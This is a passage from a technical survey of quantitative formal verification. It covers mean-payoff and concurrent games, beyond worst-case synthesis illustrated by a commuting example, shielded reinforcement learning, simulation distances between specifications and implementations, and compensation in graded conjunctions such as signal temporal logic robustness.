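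Dorfman and Zwick (2026) prove in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that this difficulty is general. Up to polynomial factors, finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, even if an optimal strategy for the opponent is also given. One can compute a best response to that strategy in polynomial time, but the response may do badly if the opponent plays differently. The November algorithm finds optimal strategies directly, so all these problems are now solvable in polynomial time.

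### When both sides move at once

If the robot and a visitor decide at the same time whether to enter a narrow passage, the game no longer has the kind of perfect information required. The robot may do best by choosing at random, and when the objective is a long-run average, even a nearly optimal strategy may need infinite memory.

Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, prove that approximate values for such games have short certificates checkable in polynomial time. This is hard because the obvious certificate, a nearly optimal strategy, can involve probabilities too small to write in polynomial space, even when the goal is only to reach a target. Deciding whether the exact value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a short arithmetic program computes a positive number. For discounted games with simultaneous moves,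 Soleymani and Farina's method approximates the values in quasi-polynomial time.

### A logic with guaranteed averages

Najib's logic, from August 2026, extends alternating-time temporal logic so that a formula can combine a temporal requirement with an average. The formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩_{mp ≥ q} ψ

means that the group C has a joint strategy that, whatever the other agents do, satisfies the temporal formula ψ and keeps the long-run average at q or above. A formula may set several such bounds, each on a different set of weights.

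In Najib's warehouse example, two robots carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay. To lift a pallet, they must choose the same bay, and other traffic may block the aisle. Each delivery adds 4 to its bay's score. If the aisle is blocked or the robots choose different bays, they enter a recovery state that subtracts 1 from both scores, and the aisle is always clear at the next attempt. The robots must serve both bays infinitely often.

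If traffic blocks every first attempt, robots that alternate between the bays pass through six states per cycle: staging, recovery, left delivery, staging, recovery and right delivery. Each score rises by 4 − 2 = 2 per cycle, so both averages are 1/3. No joint strategy can guarantee both bays a higher average, because with this traffic every delivery takes at least three states and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the two scores combined. If the aisle always stayed clear, alternating would give each bay an average of 1.

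The robots and the traffic choose their moves simultaneously, but Najib considers only strategies without randomness. Because the group fixes its strategy first, its opponents can work out each of its moves, so the model checker can process the group's move before theirs. This adds an intermediate state to every round, which would change the meaning of "next", so Najib's construction advances the automaton for ψ only once per round.

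| Strategies allowed | One average | Several averages |
|---|---|---|
| Current position only | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite memory | Complete for doubly exponential time | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| Unrestricted memory | Complete for doubly exponential time | Open |

With one average, adding the bound therefore leaves the complexity of the original logic unchanged. The complexity is much lower for simpler temporal requirements. Formulas in one widely used class require that if certain events happen infinitely often, certain others do too. A small automaton with three priorities is enough for such a formula. With unrestricted memory and one average, the November algorithm and the 2005 recursion together make model checking for this class polynomial.

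Formulas can also be nested, so one group's goal can be to reach a state from which another group can guarantee its own average. The model checker evaluates the inner formula once for each state, because a long-run average does not depend on how the play reached that state. With an energy bound, one evaluation per state would not be enough, because the second group's success would depend on how much energy the first had left.

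## A guaranteed floor with a good average: beyond worst-case synthesis

Mean-payoff and energy games treat the visitor in the hall as an opponent who always makes the most harmful move. A strategy designed for such an opponent may do needlessly badly on an ordinary day, while a strategy with the best average may do terribly on an unlucky one. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, ask for one strategy that avoids both faults. They call the task *beyond worst-case synthesis*. It starts from a game, a probabilistic model of how the opponent usually behaves, and two thresholds μ and ν. The strategy must satisfy two conditions:

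- Every play has a value above μ, whatever the opponent does.
- If the opponent follows the model, the expected value is above ν.

Almagor and Kupferman's controllers had to stay above their threshold only with probability 1. Here the floor μ applies to every play, including plays with probability 0 and plays with moves the model rules out.

### Getting to work on time

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes an employee who must reach work within 60 minutes and wants the journey to be short on average. Cycling takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 in heavy traffic, which has probability 1/10. The station is 2 minutes away, and the train ride takes 35 minutes. Each time the employee waits for a train, one comes with probability 9/10. Otherwise 3 minutes pass, and the employee can wait again or go home.

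| Strategy | Average (minutes) | Worst case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 33 | 71 |
| Wait for the train as long as it takes | 37.33 | No limit |
| Cycle | 45 | 45 |
| Wait for the train, but go home and cycle after three delays | 37.35 | 58 |

Only the last two strategies meet the deadline. An endless series of delays has probability 0, but as *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) points out, its mere possibility rules out waiting for ever. The last strategy has an average of

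0.9 × 37 + 0.09 × 40 + 0.009 × 43 + 0.001 × 58 ≈ 37.35.

The employee can try the train first because a late train still leaves time to cycle. The car is faster on average, but in the model, an employee who hits heavy traffic has to stay in it. The strategy needs memory because the employee has to count the delays.

An algorithm can find this strategy in three steps:

1. Add the time used so far to each state, up to the deadline.
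2. Delete every action that has a possible outcome from which the employee can no longer be sure to arrive on time. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Minimise the expected time over the actions that are left.

Step 2 removes the option of driving at the start. It also removes the option of waiting at minute 11, after three delays, because a fourth delay would mean arriving by bicycle at minute 61.

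### Repaying losses under a long-run average

Deleting unsafe actions is not enough to guarantee a minimum long-run average. Later gains can make up for any finite loss, so an action that does no harm when the robot takes it occasionally can still pull the average below the minimum if the robot takes it every time.

Bruyère and colleagues therefore look at *end components*, the regions of an MDP in which the robot can stay for ever and get from any state to any other. As with frequency LTL, only the region where a play settles matters in the long run. After shifting the weights so that the floor is 0, the algorithm works as follows:

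1. Remove all states from which the robot cannot guarantee an average above 0.
2. Call an end component *winning* if the robot can stay in it and guarantee an average above 0 against every move to which the model gives a positive probability. Call the others *losing*.
3. Set all weights outside the winning components to 0 and compute the best expected average. A suitable finite-memory strategy exists exactly when this number is above ν.

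Inside a winning component, the robot spends a fixed number of steps playing the strategy with the best expectation and keeps a running total. If the total is above 0 at the end, the robot starts again. If not, it plays the best worst-case strategy until it is sure to have made up the loss.

One of the paper's examples fits a delivery robot that chooses between two routes, each of which takes two steps. The safe route always earns 2. The shortcut either earns 9 or loses 1, with equal probability. Taking only the safe route guarantees an average of 1 per step. Taking only the shortcut has an expected average of 2, but a worst case of −1/2. Combining them gives these results:

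| Shortcuts in a row | Safe trips if the total is not above 0 | Guaranteed average | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/16 | 1.98 |
| 9 | 5 | 1/28 | 1.999 |

Longer series of shortcuts bring the expected average as close to 2 as desired. The probability of having a loss to repay falls exponentially with the length of the series, while the time needed to repay it grows only linearly. The guaranteed average also falls towards 0, whereas the safe route alone guarantees 1. This is allowed because the problem requires only that the guaranteed average stay above the floor, not that it do so by a wide margin.

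The opponent may also make a move that has probability 0 in the model. The robot then switches permanently to a worst-case strategy, which does not affect the expected value.

With infinite memory, the robot can reach an expected average of exactly 2 by making the series longer and longer. Infinite memory can also make a losing component useful. In another example from the paper, the floor is −1.5. At one site, each two-step job earns 4 with probability 9/10 and otherwise loses 4, so the expected average is 1.6 per step. At a second site, which the robot can never leave, the average is −1. An opponent could make every job at the first site a loss, for an average of −2, which is below the floor, so a robot with finite memory must eventually move to the second site and its average is −1.

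A robot with unlimited memory can track its exact total and move only if the total falls to 0 or below. This happens with probability 1/5, so the expected average is 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.08. (Bruyère and colleagues put the probability at 1/9, which leaves out a loss on the first job, but their conclusion still holds.) The practical difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, because a finite counter with a high limit would usually keep the robot at the first site for a very long time, and the long-run average isn't affected by anything before the move.

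### Why the two problems differ in difficulty

| | Floor alone | Expectation alone | Both | Memory for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Pseudopolynomial time; NP-hard | Pseudopolynomial |
| Mean payoff | In NP and coNP in 2013; now polynomial time | Polynomial time | In NP and coNP in 2013; now polynomial time | Pseudopolynomial; infinite memory can do better |

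For mean payoff, the algorithm solves polynomially many mean-payoff games and otherwise takes polynomial time. With the November 2026 polynomial-time algorithm for these games, the combined problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time.

For shortest paths, guaranteeing a maximum time and minimising the average time are each easy, but doing both is hard because the exact time used so far determines which actions are safe. Suppose n random delays come before a choice between a route that is fast on average but might take very long and a slower route with a fixed length. The first route is safe only if the delays add up to no more than some limit. The best average then depends on how many of the 2ⁿ combinations of delays stay within the limit, and counting them is NP-hard. A long-run average doesn't depend on the exact total at any moment, so the algorithm only has to examine behaviour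 that can repeat for ever.

A controller for mean payoff may still need a large counter. For example, if the shortcut can lose X and each safe trip gains 2, offsetting one loss takes more than X/2 safe trips.

### Several quantities and Boolean requirements

Clemente and Raskin (2015), in *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives*, extend the problem to several mean payoffs. It is then coNP-complete, whether strategies have finite or infinite memory. If the floor applies to only one quantity, the problem is in both NP and coNP. If the floors need to hold only with probability 1, it can be solved in polynomial time.

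In Clemente and Raskin's example, a server receives two kinds of task with equal probability and can work in a slow or a fast configuration. The slow configuration uses 3 units of energy per task on average but can take up to 60 units of time. The fast one uses 15 units of energy and takes at most 8 units of time. The long-run average time per task must never exceed 24 units. Their schedule serves one task slowly and three fast, which guarantees this limit, including switching time, and uses 14 units of energy per task on average.

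This schedule saves little because it switches often and always allows for the slowest tasks. With very long blocks, a fixed schedule could lower the energy to about 11.3. A controller that tracks the actual times and increases its use of the fast configuration only after a run of slow tasks could get close to 9.3.

Later gains cannot always make up for earlier losses when the requirements are Boolean. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, require one parity condition to hold on every play and a second to hold either with probability 1 or with probability above a chosen threshold. If each use of a fallback strategy counts against the second condition, a play that uses it infinitely often fails that condition, however rare the uses are.

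Their example fits a robot that must make infinitely many deliveries on every run and should, with probability 1, use the closed corridor only finitely often. At each attempt, the main door opens with probability 1/2. For delivery number i, the robot tries the door up to i times and then takes the corridor. The probability of using the corridor for that delivery is 2⁻ⁱ, so the expected number of corridor trips over the whole endless run is

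1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

With finite memory, the robot would either use the corridor infinitely often with probability 1 or risk waiting at the door forever. Berthon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable strategy exists is in both NP and coNP, as it is for a single parity condition.

The guaranteed floor can also be a Boolean requirement. In *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (2016), Almagor, Kupferman and Velner optimise an expected long-run average among strategies that satisfy a Boolean condition on every play. The robot's manager could require an answer to every request and then minimise average energy use.

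*Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) uses window mean payoff instead of a plain long-run average. The floor can be required to hold on every play, with probability 1, or with a chosen probability. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the expectation with a second, higher threshold that the run must reach with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Other recent work on combining guarantees includes *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) and *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (2026).

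*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses no probabilities. It gives each LTLf formula one value for being guaranteed and another for being observed to hold, and looks for a strategy that maximises either the total guaranteed value or the total observed value. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete.

### Samples and shields

In *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments*, Raskin and Tsai (2024) replace the probabilistic model with recorded input sequences. An LTL formula must hold whatever the environment does, and a reward machine scores the behaviour. They assume that the system's actions do not influence the environment, so the recordings stay valid whatever the system does.

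The method arranges the recordings in a tree and uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. At each node, it chooses the output that maximises the expected reward, considering only outputs after which the system can still guarantee the formula. A learning algorithm then extends these choices to a complete controller. The controller satisfies the LTL formula on all inputs, but its reward is optimal only on the recordings.

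Choosing the outputs is NP-complete, although either requirement alone is easy. Suppose a robot must accept or decline jobs one at a time, and the formula forbids accepting certain pairs. Maximising the number of accepted jobs then means finding a largest set without a forbidden pair, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

Shielding applies a similar division to reinforcement learning. A shield blocks actions that could lead to violating a safety formula, and the agent learns to maximise its reward using the rest, much as the commuting algorithm deletes unsafe actions before it minimises the average. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. It quickly learned to do so with a shield computed for the worst case. When it trained without a shield, the adversary caught it more and more often,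 and its reward stayed low.

Classical shields require a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities from samples and computes the shield for the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The agent then satisfies an LTL formula with at least a chosen probability, provided the true probabilities lie in the estimated range, which they do with high confidence. More samples narrow the range and allow higher rewards. *RECREG* (2026) can work without a model by learning a backup policy that takes over when the risk is too high. Both methods replace the absolute floor with a probabilistic one.

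### What the guarantee depends on

The floor holds only if the game includes everything the environment can do. In the commuting example, cycling always takes 45 minutes. If a puncture could add 20 minutes, no strategy would guarantee arrival within 60. A designer who includes every conceivable mishap may therefore find that no strategy guarantees the floor, but leaving some out means the guarantee can fail. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for shields by detecting when the environment breaks an assumption and repairing the specification while the system is running.

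Errors in the probabilities affect only the average. If each train were late with probability 1/2 instead of 1/10, the employee's average would rise from 37.35 to 41.1 minutes, but the worst case would still be 58. During a strike, the commute would take 58 minutes every day, 13 minutes longer than cycling straight away.

Randour and colleagues also consider strategies that must meet a separate target in each of several environments without knowing which one they face. In a variant with strikes and road accidents, the employee waits for the train at most twice before driving, and leaves the motorway after failing twice to make progress. With probability at least 95%, the employee arrives within 40 minutes if there is no strike, within 50 if there is only a strike, and within 75 if there are both a strike and an accident.

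Someone also has to choose the floor, and small changes can matter a great deal:

| Deadline (minutes) | Best strategy that always meets it | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 45–51 | Cycle | 45 |
| 52–54 | Train, turning back after one delay | 38.5 |
| 55–57 | Train, turning back after two delays | 37.45 |
| 58–60 | Train, turning back after three delays | 37.35 |
| 61–70 | Train, turning back after four to seven delays | 37.33 |
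| 71 or more | Drive | 33 |

Extending the deadline from 51 to 52 minutes saves 6.5 minutes on an average day, but extending it from 55 to 60 saves about six seconds.

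## Distances between a specification and an implementation

In most of the graded languages covered so far, the numbers are part of the specification. A manager who already has a pass-or-fail specification can instead leave it unchanged and measure how far an implementation, here a controller, is from meeting it. Both the specification and the implementation are *transition systems*, finite graphs whose edges are labelled with letters, and the measurement is a distance between them.

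Suppose the delivery robot may make at most two deliveries (*d*) in a row before it stops to charge (*c*). Three states are enough for the specification. They count the deliveries since the last charge:

| State | Next state after *d* | Next state after *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | not allowed | 0 |

One faulty controller delivers for ever and never charges. Another charges after every third delivery. A Boolean check simply rejects both.

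### Simulation with a price for cheating

Simulation, a relation that Robin Milner defined in 1971, compares two transition systems through a game. The challenger has a token on the implementation, and the matcher has one on the specification. In each round, the challenger moves along any edge, and the matcher loses if it cannot answer along an edge with the same letter. If the matcher can keep answering forever, the specification *simulates* the implementation, so every word the implementation can produce is also a word of the specification.

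In *Simulation Distances*, Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna (2010) let the matcher cheat by moving along an existing edge as if it carried a different letter. A cheating move has weight 2, and every other move by either player has weight 0. The challenger tries to maximise the penalty and the matcher tries to minimise it. The penalty is either the limit average of the weights v₀, v₁, v₂, … or their discounted sum (1 − λ)(v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + …). The value of this game is the *correctness distance* d(I, S) from the implementation I to the specification S. Since a round consists of two moves, the limit-average distance is the share of rounds in which the matcher has to cheat.

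Against the controller that never charges, the matcher moves from state 0 to 1 to 2 without cheating. The only edge from state 2 carries *c*, so the matcher has to cheat to use it for the third *d*, which returns it to state 0. The distance is 1/3. Against the controller that charges after three deliveries, the matcher also cheats on the third *d*, but can then match the *c* with the loop at state 0. The distance is 1/4, so this controller ranks as better.

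Other faulty controllers produce a stranger ranking:

| Deliveries between charges | Correctness distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 5 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 6 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| No charging at all | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

Černý and colleagues find it surprising that four deliveries in a row score better than three. The distance measures the share of letters that would have to change. Replacing the middle delivery in a run of five with a charging stop is enough to repair a six-step cycle, so only one letter in six changes. If the manager set the limit to protect the battery, five deliveries in a row are worse than three, and the distance ranks the controllers in the wrong order.

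A limit average does not depend on any finite beginning, so a controller that makes three deliveries in a row at the start and then always obeys the delivery limit has distance 0, just like a correct one. With discounting and λ = 0.9, its distance is about 0.12.

### Coverage and robustness

The *coverage distance* swaps the roles of the two systems. The challenger moves in the specification, and the matcher, who may cheat, moves in the implementation. The distance measures how much permitted behaviour the implementation lacks.

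The *robustness distance* concerns correct implementations that may suffer faults. In each round, the matcher first decides whether to allow an error, and incurs a penalty for forbidding one. The challenger then moves in the implementation and, if errors are allowed, may produce the wrong letter. The matcher must follow in the specification without cheating. The value is the share of steps at which an error could be fatal, so lower is better.

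| Controller | Correctness | Coverage | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything the specification permits | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never makes two deliveries in a row | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only charges | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The controller that only charges is the most robust of the three. If it makes two errors in a row, the result looks like two deliveries, which the specification permits, so only every third step has to be free of errors. The controller in the first row cannot tolerate any errors, because a single unplanned delivery might come just before two planned ones.

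(For the faulty controller that charges after three deliveries, the published coverage distance is 3/4. Under the definition it should be 1, since the challenger can play *cccd* repeatedly and differ from *dddc* at every step.)

The first row also shows that a system can be at robustness distance 1 from itself. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) criticises the measure for this, and notes that removing the critical points from the specification can improve the score.

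Robustness gives more natural results for error-correcting codes. Černý and colleagues measured how far three ways of sending four bits over a noisy channel are from an ideal system that tolerates any number of errors. In each case, the distance is 1 minus the error rate that the method tolerates. Sending the bits without protection has distance 1. The Hamming(7,4) code, which adds three bits and can correct one error in seven bits, has distance 6/7. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority has distance 2/3.

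*Quantitative Simulation Games* (2010), a companion work, uses coverage to measure how much an implementation restricts its environment. In its example, the specification requires a grant in the same step as a request or in the next, but forbids a grant in any step with a cancellation. An implementation that allows no cancellations has coverage distance 1/2. One that forbids cancellations only in steps with a request has distance 1/4, and one that accepts all the inputs the specification accepts has distance 0.

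### Distances along a chain of designs

Engineers often refine a specification S into a detailed design M and then into a program I. With Boolean simulation, if S simulates M and M simulates I, then S simulates I. The corresponding property of the correctness distance is the triangle inequality:

d(I, S) ≤ d(I, M) + d(M, S).

If the design is within 0.02 of the specification and the program is within 0.03 of the design, then the program is within 0.05 of the specification, and nobody has to compare the two directly.

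The proof builds a strategy for the matcher in the game between I and S from good strategies in the other two games:

1. The challenger moves in I with some letter x.
2. The strategy for I and M answers with an edge of M. Let y be the true letter on that edge, so y differs from x only if this strategy cheats.
3. The strategy for M and S treats y as the challenger's move and answers with an edge of S.
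4. The matcher takes that edge of S in answer to x.

If neither strategy cheats, the edge of S carries x and the move incurs no penalty. Every cheat in the combined game therefore corresponds to at least one cheat in the other two games. The lower limit average of a sum may differ from the sum of the lower limit averages, as in the example of the robot with doubling spells. With finite-memory strategies, however, every play eventually repeats a cycle, so its averages converge.

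The bound can be loose. Let M allow up to three deliveries in a row, and let I charge after every fourth delivery. Then d(I, M) = 1/5 and d(M, S) = 1/4, which gives a bound of 9/20 on d(I, S). The actual distance is only 1/5, because changing one letter per cycle repairs both violations.

### Large systems

Two further results bound the distance for systems too large to compare directly. If two components run in step, the distance for the whole system is at most the sum of the components' distances. If they take turns, it is at most the average of the two distances, weighted by each component's long-run share of the steps. For example, if a component with distance 1/4 takes three quarters of the steps and a correct component takes the rest, the distance for the whole system is at most 3/16.

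Abstraction merges states into groups. An *existential* abstraction has an edge between two groups if some state in the first has an edge to some state in the second, while a *universal* one requires an edge between every such pair. Černý and colleagues prove that

d(I_univ, S_exist) ≤ d(I, S) ≤ d(I_exist, S_univ),

so two comparisons between small systems bound the distance between the large ones.

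Computing the distance means solving a mean-payoff game. Because the only weights are 0 and 2, even the older pseudopolynomial algorithms solve the game in polynomial time. Inclusion between limit-average automata, by contrast, is undecidable.

The distance also extends to specifications with liveness requirements, and it stays computable in polynomial time if these are Büchi conditions. For Streett conditions, which require that certain events recur if others do, the best algorithm in 2010 took exponential time. With a liveness requirement, the matcher may need infinite memory, like the robot that had to keep visiting the service station. In one of Černý and colleagues' examples, a matcher with m memory states achieves 1/2 + 1/(2m), and only one with infinite memory achieves 1/2.

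### Error models

The rule that the matcher may relabel existing edges is an *error model*, and the distance depends heavily on it. Suppose the specification requires the robot to alternate between charging and delivering, *cdcd…*, and a controller does the same one step out of phase, *dcdc…*. Relabelling an edge still moves the matcher to the next state, so the two never get back in phase and the distance is 1, the worst possible. If the matcher could stay in place for one round at a penalty, doing so once would bring them into phase, and the limit-average distance would be 0. The manager has to decide whether a shift in time is a serious fault or no fault.

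The original model also gives every wrong letter the same penalty, so a controller that enters the closed corridor on 1% of its steps scores better than one that uses the wrong mailbox on 2%.

Černý, Chmelík and colleagues (2012), in *Interface Simulation Distances*, let the designer set the prices. They compare components with inputs and outputs. An implementation should accept every input that the specification accepts and produce only outputs that the specification permits, so the challenger picks inputs from the specification and outputs from the implementation. An error model M gives the price M(a, b) of using b in place of a, or forbids the exchange. It must satisfy

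M(a, a) = 0 and M(a, c) ≤ M(a, b) + M(b, c).

The second condition ensures that the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but it restricts the penalties the designer can assign. Suppose the penalty is 1 for leaving a parcel at the door instead of handing it over, and also 1 for leaving it in the hall instead of at the door. The penalty for leaving it in the hall instead of handing it over can then be at most 2, even if the manager considers it ten times as bad.

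One case study examines a protocol that sends messages over an unreliable medium. The specification may retry without limit or abort. The first implementation reports a failure after one unsuccessful attempt, and the second after two. The error model allows "fail" in place of "abort" with a penalty of 1. The first implementation's worst cycle is send, transmit, negative reply, fail. One of these four actions is wrong, so the distance is 1/4. The second implementation's cycle has two more actions, so its distance is 1/6.

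Composing two interfaces with the same third interface never increases the distance between them if the components are compatible and the error model does not change the actions they share with the third. When Černý, Chmelík and colleagues added a medium that cannot fail twice in a row, the distances fell to 1/8 and 0. With this medium, the second protocol never reports a failure.

In their other case study, two codes send two-bit messages as five bits, of which at most one may flip. The code that can correct the error should have distance 0. The code that can only detect it produces one wrong output in a cycle of seven actions, for a distance of 1/7. (The paper prints these values the other way round, against its own conclusion that the correcting code is better.)

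### The same words at a positive distance

Suppose the robot repeatedly loads a parcel (*l*) and takes it to either the mail room (*m*) or reception (*r*). In the implementation, the robot chooses the destination after loading. The specification has two edges labelled *l*, one leading to a state that allows only *m* and the other to a state that allows only *r*. Both systems produce the same words.

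The matcher still has to choose one of the *l* edges before knowing the destination, and the challenger can then pick the other destination. The matcher therefore has to cheat once every two rounds, so the distance is 1/2. The distance in the opposite direction is 0. For a manager who cares only about the robot's trajectories, both distances should be 0.

With a deterministic specification, correct controllers always get distance 0, because the matcher never has to choose between edges with the same letter. Faulty controllers can still get a distance that is too high, because the matcher may be able to cheat along several edges and the best choice can depend on later letters.

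### Linear and branching metrics

De Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga (2005), in *Linear and Branching System Metrics*, define distances of both kinds for systems whose states carry values, such as a position or a battery level. Let diff(s, t) be the largest difference between corresponding values in states s and t, and let α ≤ 1 be a discount factor. The *linear distance* compares whole trajectories:

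The distance from a state s to a state t is L(s, t) = sup over trajectories σ from s of ( inf over trajectories ρ from t of ( supᵢ αⁱ · diff(σᵢ, ρᵢ) ) ). Two trajectories are compared position by position, with the difference at position i multiplied by αⁱ, and the largest result is the distance between them. L(s, t) measures how closely trajectories from t can match a trajectory from s in the worst case.

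The *branching distance* compares one step at a time, and is the least solution of

B(s, t) = max{ diff(s, t), α · sup over successors s′ of s of ( inf over successors t′ of t of B(s′, t′) ) }.

The linear distance is never larger than the branching distance, because in the linear case the matcher sees the challenger's whole trajectory before answering. The two distances are equal if all values are true or false and both systems are deterministic, but with numerical values they can differ even for deterministic systems. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a robot starts in the middle of a hallway, at position 1/2. The specification sends it straight to one end, position 0 or 1, where it stays. The implementation waits one step in the middle and then goes to either end. Without discounting, the linear distance is 1/2, since the matcher can pick the right end in advance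 and is wrong only during the wait. The branching distance is 1, since the matcher must choose an end while the implementation is still waiting, and the implementation can then go to the other end.

| | Linear distance | Branching distance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the same trajectories | Always 0 | Can be positive |
| Computation | PSPACE-complete, even for deterministic systems with numerical values | Polynomial time |
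| Limits the difference in value of | Formulas of a quantitative LTL without "until" | Formulas of a quantitative μ-calculus |

The last row connects distances with graded formulas. If a formula φ of this quantitative LTL has the value φ(S) on the worst trajectory of the specification, then

φ(I) ≥ φ(S) − L(I, S).

An implementation within 0.1 of a specification that guarantees 0.8 guarantees at least 0.7. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that if every state has finitely many successors, no number smaller than the distance L(I, S) bounds this drop for all formulas.

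These metrics measure the largest deviation, whereas the limit-average correctness distance measures how often deviations occur. If any two different letters differ by 1, the metrics cannot rank the two faulty controllers from the start of this section, because both first break the limit at the third letter and so both get α².

In *The Quantitative Linear-Time–Branching-Time Spectrum*, Fahrenberg and Legay (2014) take as input a way of comparing two trajectories, such as the largest difference, a discounted sum or a limit average. They then use a game to define a family of distances between systems, which vary with what the challenger may do. For example, if the challenger may switch between the two systems as often as desired, the result is a distance based on bisimulation, a symmetric and stricter relation than simulation. They prove that these distances are in general topologically inequivalent,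 so systems that are close under one need not be close under another.

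## When one requirement can buy off another

Most specifications contain several requirements. In Boolean logic, "and" can only mean that both requirements hold. Once each requirement has a grade, there are many ways to combine the grades, and some allow *compensation*, where a good grade on one requirement makes up for a bad grade on another.

Suppose two delivery robots have these grades for safety and speed:

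| | Safety | Speed | Average | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Robot B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

The fast, unsafe robot scores higher than Robot B under the average, but Robot B scores clearly higher under the minimum and narrowly higher under the product. The Łukasiewicz conjunction of fuzzy logic, max(0, x + y − 1), gives the same ranking as the average because both depend only on the sum of the grades.

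### Three conditions that only the minimum meets

Three conditions on a graded "and" look reasonable:

- Monotonicity: raising one grade never lowers the result.
- Idempotence: x ∧ x = x, so stating a requirement twice changes nothing.
- Unit: x ∧ 1 = 1 ∧ x = x, so adding a fully met requirement changes nothing.

On grades from 0 to 1, only the minimum meets all three. If x ≤ y, then

x = x ∧ x ≤ x ∧ y ≤ x ∧ 1 = x.

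The two inequalities follow from monotonicity, because x ≤ y ≤ 1. So x ∧ y equals x, the smaller grade, and the same argument works when y is smaller. Correspondingly, Klement and colleagues (2004) state that the minimum is the only t-norm (the standard kind of fuzzy conjunction) for which every grade is idempotent.

The average fails the unit condition, since the average of 0.4 and 1 is 0.7, not 0.4. Anyone who can add requirements to the list can therefore easily inflate a score. If a supplier adds four requirements that no robot could fail, a robot with a safety grade of 0.4 gets an average of 0.88.

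The product is not idempotent, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A requirement that appears twice therefore counts twice. This can easily happen by accident when two requirements overlap, such as "keep away from people" and "keep away from visitors".

Douven (2021) writes in *Fuzzy Concept Combination* that no t-norm is compensatory. The product never exceeds the lower of the two grades, but it still allows tradeoffs when someone uses it to choose between robots. Robot A's product of 0.40 beats the 0.36 of a robot with 0.6 on both requirements. The product fails idempotence and the geometric mean √(xy) fails the unit condition, but they rank every pair of robots the same way. Which of the two conditions fails therefore makes no difference to a manager who only compares robots on a fixed list of requirements.

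### Signal temporal logic and masking

The minimum depends only on the lowest grade. A robot with grades (0.4, 1.0) gets the same value as one with (0.4, 0.4), so the higher grade is *masked*.

The best-known place where this happens is signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. It describes real-valued signals, such as a position or a temperature. Its basic propositions are inequalities of the form h(x) ≥ 0, and its temporal operators have time limits. For example, F_[a,b] φ requires φ to hold at some time between a and b from now. In 2010, Alexandre Donzé and Maler gave each formula a *robustness* value ρ at each time t:

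- ρ(h(x) ≥ 0, t) = h(x(t))
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)), with the maximum for "or"
- ρ(G_[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F_[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times
- ρ(φ U_[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over the same times t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′)

The signal satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. The size of the value is a safety margin, because the verdict stays the same if noise changes every h(x) by less than |ρ|. This guarantee depends on the minimum.

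Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the position margin is 1, so the formula has robustness 1 at every battery level from 31 to 100. Dividing each margin by its signal's range helps a little, because the position margin becomes 0.1 and the battery level then affects robustness up to 40, but not above it.

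Masking also happens over time. F keeps only the value at the best moment and G only the value at the worst, so G gives a signal that briefly comes close to a limit the same value as one that stays equally close throughout.

### Alternatives to the minimum in STL

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum with the *arithmetic-geometric mean* (AGM). For grades x and y between −1 and 1, it is

- √((1 + x)(1 + y)) − 1 if both are positive
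- (min(x, 0) + min(y, 0))/2 otherwise.

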